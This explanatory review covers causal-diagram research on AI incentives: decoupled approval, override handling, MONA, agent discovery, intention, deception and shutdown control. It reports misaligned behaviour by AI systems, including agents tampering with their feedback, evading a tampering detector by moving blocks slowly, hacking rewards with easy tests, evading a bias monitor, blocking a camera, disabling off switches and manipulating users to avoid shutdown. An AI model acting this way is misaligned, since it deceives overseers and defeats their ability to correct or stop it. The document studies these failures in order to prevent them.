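In an invented example, an assistant can either do its work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval the system records next. If training scores the action taken, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10. Now suppose training is decoupled and the assistant presses the button half the time. A question about working gets an average recorded approval of 1 + 5 = 6, and a question about pressing gets 0 + 5 = 5. Working's average is one point higher however often the assistant presses the button.

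The proof for policy gradients, a family of methods that directly adjust the probability of each action, is short. Let k be the action in the question, δ(s, k) the true approval in state s, and c the corruption that the executed action causes. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The corruption term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. One factor is always zero, since raising the probability of some actions lowers that of others by the same amount. Corruption therefore does not change the average update.

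The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to approval whatever the question is. It would fail if an action raised approval only for questions about itself, as when an assistant convinces its supervisor that persuasive assistants are good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples for reward and can open a door to reach a bigger apple. The system stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in that world, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the reward the agent really earned.

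| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

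Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, and decoupling then removed roughly half or more of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. These are averages over only two training runs per method. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and a human supervisor would be less accurate.

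The detector was a second network that penalised tampering and ended the episode when it found any. It caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not encountered before. But an agent trained against it learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and evaded it in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not depend on anyone recognising tampering. Its drawback is that supervisors must judge a great many actions without ever seeing the results.

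Uesato and colleagues derive the agent's incentives from the learning algorithm instead of a causal influence diagram, because the same feedback can create different incentives under different algorithms. For example, their decoupled version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, needs a correction because the agent asks for feedback on some actions more often than others. Without the correction, it can converge on tampering. A diagram therefore has to show what the algorithm optimises, which may differ from what its designers intended.

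### When a supervisor overrides the agent

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are not always carried out, for instance because a human takes over the steering wheel. The paper adds a node to the diagram for the override rule, with an arrow to the action that is carried out. An algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives can work around the rule in two ways. It can steer towards states where the rule does not apply, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can adopt a policy that passes inspection.

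Some common algorithms do neither, because their formulas leave the override out. Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The formula takes for granted that the agent will be able to carry out that best action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, as long as training keeps trying every action in every state. In the diagram for Q-learning, then, the arrow from the override rule to the action is missing, and the incentive to defeat the rule disappears with it.

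SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish a virtual version, which uses the action that the policy selects, from an empirical version, which uses the action actually executed, including any override. Like Q-learning, virtual SARSA ignores overrides. Empirical SARSA takes future overrides into account but not the present one, so it has an incentive to avoid supervised states but none to pass inspection. For some problems, it has no stable solution.

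In one experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, they earn 2 and 3. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and forces it to abort, at a cost of 3, if it cheats there. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 training runs:

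- Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose the real task, tried to cheat everywhere and were caught.
- Empirical SARSA chose the simulation and cheated there, although honest work in the real task would have paid more.
- Evolution strategies, which test whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, found a policy that was honest in the simulation and cheated in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms that were caught are the safest here, despite their low scores, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

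The weakness of an algorithm that ignores overrides is that it ignores all of them. In one grid, the agent can disable its off switch, and in another, it can drink whisky that makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A designer can get good behaviour in both cases by treating drunkenness as part of the world and interruption as an override, but must know in advance which disturbances the agent should plan for. The convergence proofs also cover only agents that store a separate value for every state and action, which large neural networks do not.

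### Leaving one path out of the score

A variable can be dangerous for an agent to influence even if it is not part of the reward process or the agent's supervision. For example, a recommender can change its readers' political views, and it would be hard to write a reward for the right views. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The market price of an asset is another example, because the law may forbid a trading system from trying to move it.

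Their diagram splits the state at each step into a delicate part Z and a remainder S. They cut the arrows from the agent's actions to Z, and also those from S to Z, so that the agent cannot reach Z indirectly. The cut applies only to the objective, and the world itself stays as it was. In the objective, Z takes the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action ā. For an action a, with the agent's later behaviour held fixed, the score is the expected utility

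E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

which counts everything a does except what it does by way of Z. For the recommender, with a neutral post as the default, this amounts to scoring each post on the clicks it would get from readers whose opinions had not changed.

Over more than one time step, no experiment can measure this score, because S influences both Z and the reward. Measuring it would require knowing both the value S takes after the real action and the value it would have taken in the same case after the default action. A simulator can compute both. Designers can also approximate Z by simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how Z normally changes, or keeping Z fixed at its present value. Two earlier proposals correspond to these choices. Evaluating the future with the current reward function amounts to treating the reward function as delicate and keeping it fixed, and decoupled approval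 amounts to simulating a default policy identical to the agent's own.

In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as fixed takes the long way. If this agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way, because the path is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptability desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

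Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, averaging over 100 runs. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but their loyalty to the service as something the system could legitimately build. All three approximations slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them.

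The method therefore helps only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since people already live with many competing influences, but they see no general way to prove stability. They add that several earlier proposals assumed it without saying so. The method also requires the designer to know in advance which variables are delicate.

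### MONA: cutting off the future

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that does not need such a list. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired plan whose steps would not be enough on their own. For example, an early step might weaken the evaluation of a later one. Human overseers may be unable to recognise such a plan even after watching the agent carry it out, so the method has to work without detecting it.

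The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the present reward plus later rewards, discounted by a factor γ:

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …

MONA chooses each action to maximise only

r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This judgement is what lets the agent learn long plans. An agent can learn to lay foundations before building, because the overseer understands why foundations are useful. Training gives it no reason to learn a step whose only benefit is a later payoff that the overseer did not foresee.

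In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, action a_i affects the state s_i that follows it, each state affects the next, and every state has an arrow to a reward that counts towards the score. In MONA's diagram, the states are linked in the same way, but the only utility nodes for action a_i are r_i^I and r_i^A, so the later rewards are still shown but no longer count towards the score.

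By Theorem 3.1, when choosing a_i, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end, while a MONA agent has one only on s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A.

The proof uses the path criterion. In the ordinary diagram, the path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j connects the action to every later reward through all the states in between. In MONA's diagram, a_i still affects later states, but no path runs from them to a utility node. The approval r_i^A remains on a path, so the agent still gains by making its overseer think well of a bad action, but it no longer gains by acting now to raise its approval at a later step.

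Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. The first two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward from the second step could influence what the model learned about the first.

In the first task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's score depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes, so the model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but very easy to pass. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, and trained it ten times with each method. Ordinary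 reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests and poor programs that passed them. The model got a higher measured reward than it did with MONA, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests that it had not written. The models trained with MONA also tried cheating strategies during training, but did not learn them.

In the second task, the model decides on invented loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time, but matches the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. To test whether nationality influenced decisions, they changed it and left the rest of the application alone. Across five runs with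 each method, ordinary reinforcement learning produced decisions that depended on nationality, with almost no penalties from the monitor. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

The third experiment is a grid world based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. There are two boxes, so an agent that blocks the camera with one can score twice. The researchers computed the best behaviour for different planning horizons, and gave the agent approval based on how useful each move was to a policy that pushes in one box without blocking the camera. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval,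 the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the hack.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried a variant of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model completed the task and the result served as the approval for the first step. This resembles decoupled approval and removes any reason for the model to cooperate with its later self. But the model could still gain by influencing the frozen copy, and its decisions came to depend on nationality again.

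A theorem in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. If the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that the method can perform well. But if the original reward is flawed, the policy that is optimal for it is the reward hack. In the grid world, the policy that earns the most reward blocks the camera, and the experiment worked because the approval came from a policy that did not block it. The overseer's forecasts therefore need to reflect what people want to happen, which may not be what earns the most reward.

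Farquhar and colleagues list possible sources of approval in rough order of safety. The safest is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The researchers expect that it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action is to an agent that will carry on with the task, which allows plans that people could evaluate but not invent. Further down the list, overseers could consult a prediction market, but traders might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that it would come from cheating. In the least safe option, the approval reproduces the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method has no benefit.

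MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, and a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear in a single reply. Designers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which for a very capable system might mean very short steps. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so it does not show that a trained model will never carry out a multi-step hack. A model might take the first step of one by accident, or may have acquired a tendency towards such plans elsewhere in its training.

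A shorter horizon does not always make an agent weaker. The paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

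MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn a brilliant move that looks like a mistake to its overseer, such as the 37th move in the second game that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with approval based on an expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much reward as perfect imitation of that expert, but they expect ordinary reinforcement learning to earn more than either. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

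## How was the theory extended to agency, deception and human control?

The tests for incentives start from a finished diagram, in which someone has already decided which variable is the agent's decision, which is its utility, and that there is only one agent. When a system consists of several learning parts, those choices can be the hardest part of the analysis, and a mistake in them makes every later conclusion unreliable. Between 2021 and 2024, members of the working group and their co-authors developed a way to find agents by experiment and a way to model several at once. They also used the diagrams to define intention, deception, harm and human control.

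### What counts as an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

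They turn this idea into a test using mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, every variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which represents the rule connecting the variable to its causes. A chance variable's mechanism is its table of probabilities, and a decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. Philip Dawid drew similar nodes in 2002 but did not study links between them. An arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D means that a change in how X behaves leads to a change in the policy for D.

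The paper's small example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the side it didn't choose with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It would also switch if the ice made it slip 75% of the time. So the mouse's policy has two incoming arrows, one from the mechanism for its position and one from the mechanism for getting the cheese.

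The mouse has to be able to learn about these changes, so the experimenters could alter the ice in every trial and wait for the mouse to form a new habit. Pushing the mouse to one side in a single trial is an intervention on its position and doesn't change its habit.

The next step separates the mouse's goal from its means by cutting off a variable's effects on the rest of the graph. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese, the mouse's goal, has no further effects in the graph to cut off, so the mouse keeps adjusting to changes in where the cheese is. A second cut removes the effect of the mouse's choice of direction on its position. The mouse's policy then stops responding to the cheese, which confirms that the choice is a decision. An arrow between two mechanisms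 is terminal if it remains after the first kind of cut and disappears after the second.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Fix every variable and every mechanism except one, vary one of the fixed ones, and see whether the free one changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the one that varied to the one that changed. Repeat for every pair.
2. Use the two cuts to find the terminal arrows.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

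Unlike the incentive criteria, this procedure does not need the graph in advance. It does need a list of variables and a way to intervene on every one of them and on every mechanism. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents choose the best policy in every situation, whatever the experimenters change.
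- An agent that faces several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
- The experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

The second and fifth are hard to meet. Trained systems are rarely optimal in every situation, and few experimenters can rewrite every rule outside a software simulation. Kenton and colleagues reasoned through their examples and did not run the procedure on a trained system.

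It may seem odd that, under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Likewise, the training process of a reinforcement learning system usually counts as an agent, but the trained policy usually doesn't once training has stopped, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

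Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that a system choosing between two actions already has a description too short to compress. They add that the test depends only on behaviour, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Alex Flint describes optimising systems as moving predictably towards a small set of target states, but does not specify which part of the system is the agent.

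The causal test can also give wrong labels. If a robot and a person share one utility, as when the robot's task is to help the person get what they want, the procedure labels them as a single agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only through the way another agent responds to its policy, the procedure can mislabel the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables. The labels also depend on which variables are included. If the real utility is left out, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities.

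### Mistakes in earlier diagrams

The method exposed an ambiguity in the group's own work. *Agent Incentives* had proposed removing a recommender's incentive to change readers' opinions by scoring it on predicted clicks. Such predictors are commonly trained on past readers' clicks. If readers began to react differently to posts, the predictor would change with the new data, and so would the recommender's policy. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the system would then be influencing readers' opinions in a goal-directed way. The original design is safe only if the predictions come from another source, and the diagram does not show their source.

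Kenton and colleagues write that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, because one diagram can support two opposite conclusions. They therefore limit its use to cases where the criteria are reliable, which requires that no mechanism except the agent's policy depends on another. This condition often holds for physical processes, but a designer has to check it for any part of a system that learns.

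Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised a related doubt in private in 2019. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those estimates to pick actions. The critic's score depends on how closely its estimates match the reward. A reasonable-looking diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. According to the path criterion, this system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although it plainly does so.

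The discovery procedure finds two agents here, so the single-agent criteria do not apply. A simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also correct, and it shows the expected incentives. Kenton and colleagues left a multi-agent concept of incentives to future work.

### Games, and when an intervention happens

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds causation to Koller and Milch's multi-agent diagrams. In a causal game, every arrow between facts about the world is causal, so interventions are well defined. A structural causal game adds the functions needed for counterfactuals.

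In a job-market example, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and can go to university, which lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy one's by 2. The firm's automated hiring system has information about the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

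Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Workers get a payoff of 4 or 3, and would get nothing without a degree. The firm earns 0.5 on average from each graduate it hires, and would lose 0.5 on average from each one it rejected.

If the university closes after the firm has settled its hiring rule, nobody has a degree, the system rejects everyone and workers get 0. If the firm knows about the closure when it chooses its rule, it hires everyone, because the average worker is still worth hiring, and workers get 5. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions, respectively. In the mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention changes the worker's decision, while a pre-policy intervention changes the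 mechanism behind it, to which the firm's policy can respond. Standard models of games do not represent this difference. A game theorist could write down a separate game for each case, but a single causal game can represent both.

The answer can also depend on which equilibrium the players are in. In another equilibrium of the same game, the firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university, so the closure changes nothing. Causal questions about games are therefore often about whether something holds in every equilibrium. This dependence on the equilibrium appears as a loop in the mechanised graph, because each player's policy depends on the other's.

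The framework requires the graph in advance and an assumption about how players choose their policies, which can be the usual best response or something weaker, such as settling for a policy close to the best. It also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and payoffs. A graphical criterion then shows which mechanisms a policy depends on. For example, a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs.

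A 2021 conference paper by Hammond and co-authors had already introduced subgames to these diagrams. A subgame is a part of a game that players can analyse by itself, and its main use is to rule out empty threats. Suppose a café threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. The rival knows whether its own rent is high or low, but the café doesn't. The café would lose 1 in a price war and earn 1 by sharing the market, so it would not carry out the threat if the rival opened. But if the threat keeps the rival away, the café never has to carry it out, and the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

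In a game tree, the café's decision does not start a subgame, because the café can't tell whether it is on the high-rent or the low-rent branch. The diagram shows that the rival's rent doesn't affect the café's payoff once the rival has opened, so the café's decision forms its own subgame and the threat is ruled out. Hammond and colleagues point out that a diagram often has more subgames than the matching tree, which rules out more empty threats and makes equilibria faster to compute.

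*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, uses the difference between changing a decision and changing the policy behind it to classify philosophical theories of rational choice. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory intervenes on the choice alone, which cannot affect a prediction already made, and recommends taking both. Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy, which also determined the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed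 box.

### Acting with an intention

An instrumental control incentive shows that, in a given situation, an agent could change its score by influencing a variable. It doesn't show that a particular agent acted for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention to capture that reason. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

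In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

This version needs two refinements. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, when none of these would be enough alone. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, provided the set contains nothing unnecessary. This condition excludes the newsletter that the donor also receives from the charity. The second refinement concerns luck. If a spy signals a submarine towards a minefield, but the signal is lost and the submarine goes there by chance, the spy did not intentionally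 cause it to go there. So an intention applies only in particular settings, each of which is one combination of values for the background variables.

In the formal definition, the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. It intentionally causes the outcomes Y in the settings W if

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

and neither Y nor W can be any smaller. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when, in the settings W, the variables Y keep the values that π would have given them.

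In the recommender example, the provocative post got clicks 45% of the time and the neutral one 30%. If the neutral post hardened readers' opinions just as much, it would also get 45%. The recommender therefore hardens opinions intentionally, except when the reader would have clicked anyway. If the provocative post also lost a few clicks by irritating readers, there would be an instrumental control incentive on irritation too. But the neutral post would get fewer clicks if it irritated readers as much, so the recommender would not intend the irritation.

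The two concepts nevertheless have the same graphical criterion. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome variable to its utility, and that for every diagram with such a path, the agent has that intention in at least one model. Applying this result requires knowing the diagram in advance. They also prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome is an actual cause of it according to its own model of the world.

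That last condition separates the definition from its main rival, which Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under their definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable and the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. For example, a system might run a video app to maximise viewing time. Some users fall asleep with the app on, which gives the longest viewing time, but the system cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the rival definition, the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep, whereas under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, it intends people to watch only when its choice of video keeps them watching.

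The definition uses the agent's own beliefs about the world, which matters in an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle.

Lawyers might find the definition too narrow. The legal scholar Hal Ashton lists requirements for a concept of intent that courts could apply to algorithms, including that a near-certain side effect can count as indirectly intended. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues cover only direct intent, so under their definition the deaths would be an unintended side effect, like Alice's car.

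### Testing for intentions

An AI system's model of the world is hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an outcome was one of a system's reasons for acting if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. This definition agrees with the subjective one if the system chooses optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. An observer does not need to know the system's utility, but must model the situation with the same variables and causal links as the system does.

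Ward and colleagues apply the test to two kinds of system. The first is a set of agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A complete test would also have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which they consider infeasible.

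The second system is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The researchers gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and looked for a change in the meaning of its reply:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. The test concludes that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help.
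- With instructions to make the user say "banana" once, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but went on hinting when the user mentioned an apple.
- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". An intermediate step can therefore count as intended.

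These are single exchanges, with no repeated trials or success rates, so they illustrate the definition more than they measure anything.

A fourth exchange shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

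Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have registered what the text was about until the user named it, in which case the example resembles that of Louis and his uncle. Or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the verdict may be right. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, just as giving someone stolen money to study the effect of wealth changes more than their wealth. Almost any sentence added to a prompt carries the same risk.

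The test also assumes that GPT-4 is close to an agent in the required sense. Ward and colleagues argue that it adapts to many kinds of changes in its prompt, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way. Later experiments on trained models try to measure this.

### Deception and harm

An earlier paper by Ward, Toni and colleagues, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), defines deception in terms of intention. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to hold a false belief that the first agent does not hold. Beliefs, like intentions, are hard to observe in machines, so the paper defines them through behaviour too. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true.

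For example, suppose a seller knows that a car has a faulty engine and polishes it so that a buyer will pay the price of a sound one. This is deception because the seller knows about the fault and intends the buyer to act as though the car were sound. If the seller also thought the engine was fine, the buyer would be mistaken but not deceived. The main result is a set of graphical criteria for deception, which again require the diagram in advance. The researchers also used these results to reduce deception in reinforcement learning agents and language models. In the language-model experiments, the model's goal was to have evaluators judge it truthful, which could lead to deception.

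*Counterfactual Harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, defines an action as harmful to a person to the extent that they would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. One drug saves 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on the rest, so 80% recover. Another saves everyone who would have died but kills 40% of those who would have recovered, so 80% recover as well. A trial that counts recoveries cannot distinguish the two, but the second drug kills one patient in five, all of whom would have lived without it. Richens and his co-authors prove that a system whose objective ignores counterfactuals will choose harmful policies after some changes in its environment. The weakness of the approach is that someone has to choose the default action and supply a causal model detailed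 enough to compute the counterfactual.

### Staying in control of shutdown

People can recover from many mistakes by an AI system if they can still switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues gave the name corrigibility to a broader property. A corrigible agent accepts correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and makes sure people can also correct any new agents it builds. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines the part that concerns shutdown.

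Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could ignore a request to stop and open a new chat window. In the diagram, the chatbot's first decision affects the user's request H, which the chatbot sees before making its second decision. The second decision affects S, which records whether the chatbot and any agents it created have shut down. S in turn affects U, the user's utility rather than the chatbot's. In the three cases below, 0 stands for shutdown or a neutral level of utility.

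A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user asks for shutdown, it happens, even in circumstances where the user would not normally have asked.
- Vigilance: the user asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue would be worse. An agent can undermine this by lying or withholding information.
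- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down must not leave the user below the neutral level on average. Otherwise the agent could make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a service that people cannot do without.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never leaves the user with negative expected utility. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. So the user does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which would give an expected utility of at least 0 because the policy is cautious.

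An agent could also protect its user by working out for itself when to stop, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. This too guarantees a benefit if the agent is cautious, but it leaves the user with less control. For example, a chatbot could manipulate its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they ask. This chatbot shuts down exactly when it should. But if a user's preferences changed so that they simply wanted it to obey, it would still do the opposite of what they asked, and their utility would be −1 instead of the 0 that shutdown would bring.

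A theorem generalises this contrast by showing that the system is obedient and the user vigilant if and only if the system leaves the user at least as well off as shutdown would, under every change in the user's values and behaviour that does not make them less vigilant. This confirms most of a conjecture by Alexander Turner and Michael Dennis about why corrigibility is worth having.

Carey and Everitt compare four ways to produce such an agent. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the request. But the agent then plans its first decision as if the request will never come, so it may build other agents that nobody can stop. Causal indifference fixes this by having the agent prepare for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets. Like other path-specific objectives,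 this method removes one causal path from the objective.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep its operator informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the operator raises the agent's reward for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Both kinds of agent therefore manipulate the operator, who sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that they would want. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas immediate shutdown would give 0.

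The third method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the person's utility the agent's objective and has the agent learn it from the person's behaviour. This works if the agent can infer what the person values, but it can fail badly if the agent makes a wrong assumption about the person. In another counterexample, an operator wants one of three actions, and the agent can manipulate the operator, which might garble their report of which one they want. If the agent correctly guesses how manipulation affects the report, it can decode it and gain more than 2/3 on average, but if it guesses wrongly, the operator gets −2/3. Leaving the operator alone and doing as they ask gives 2/3 in either case.

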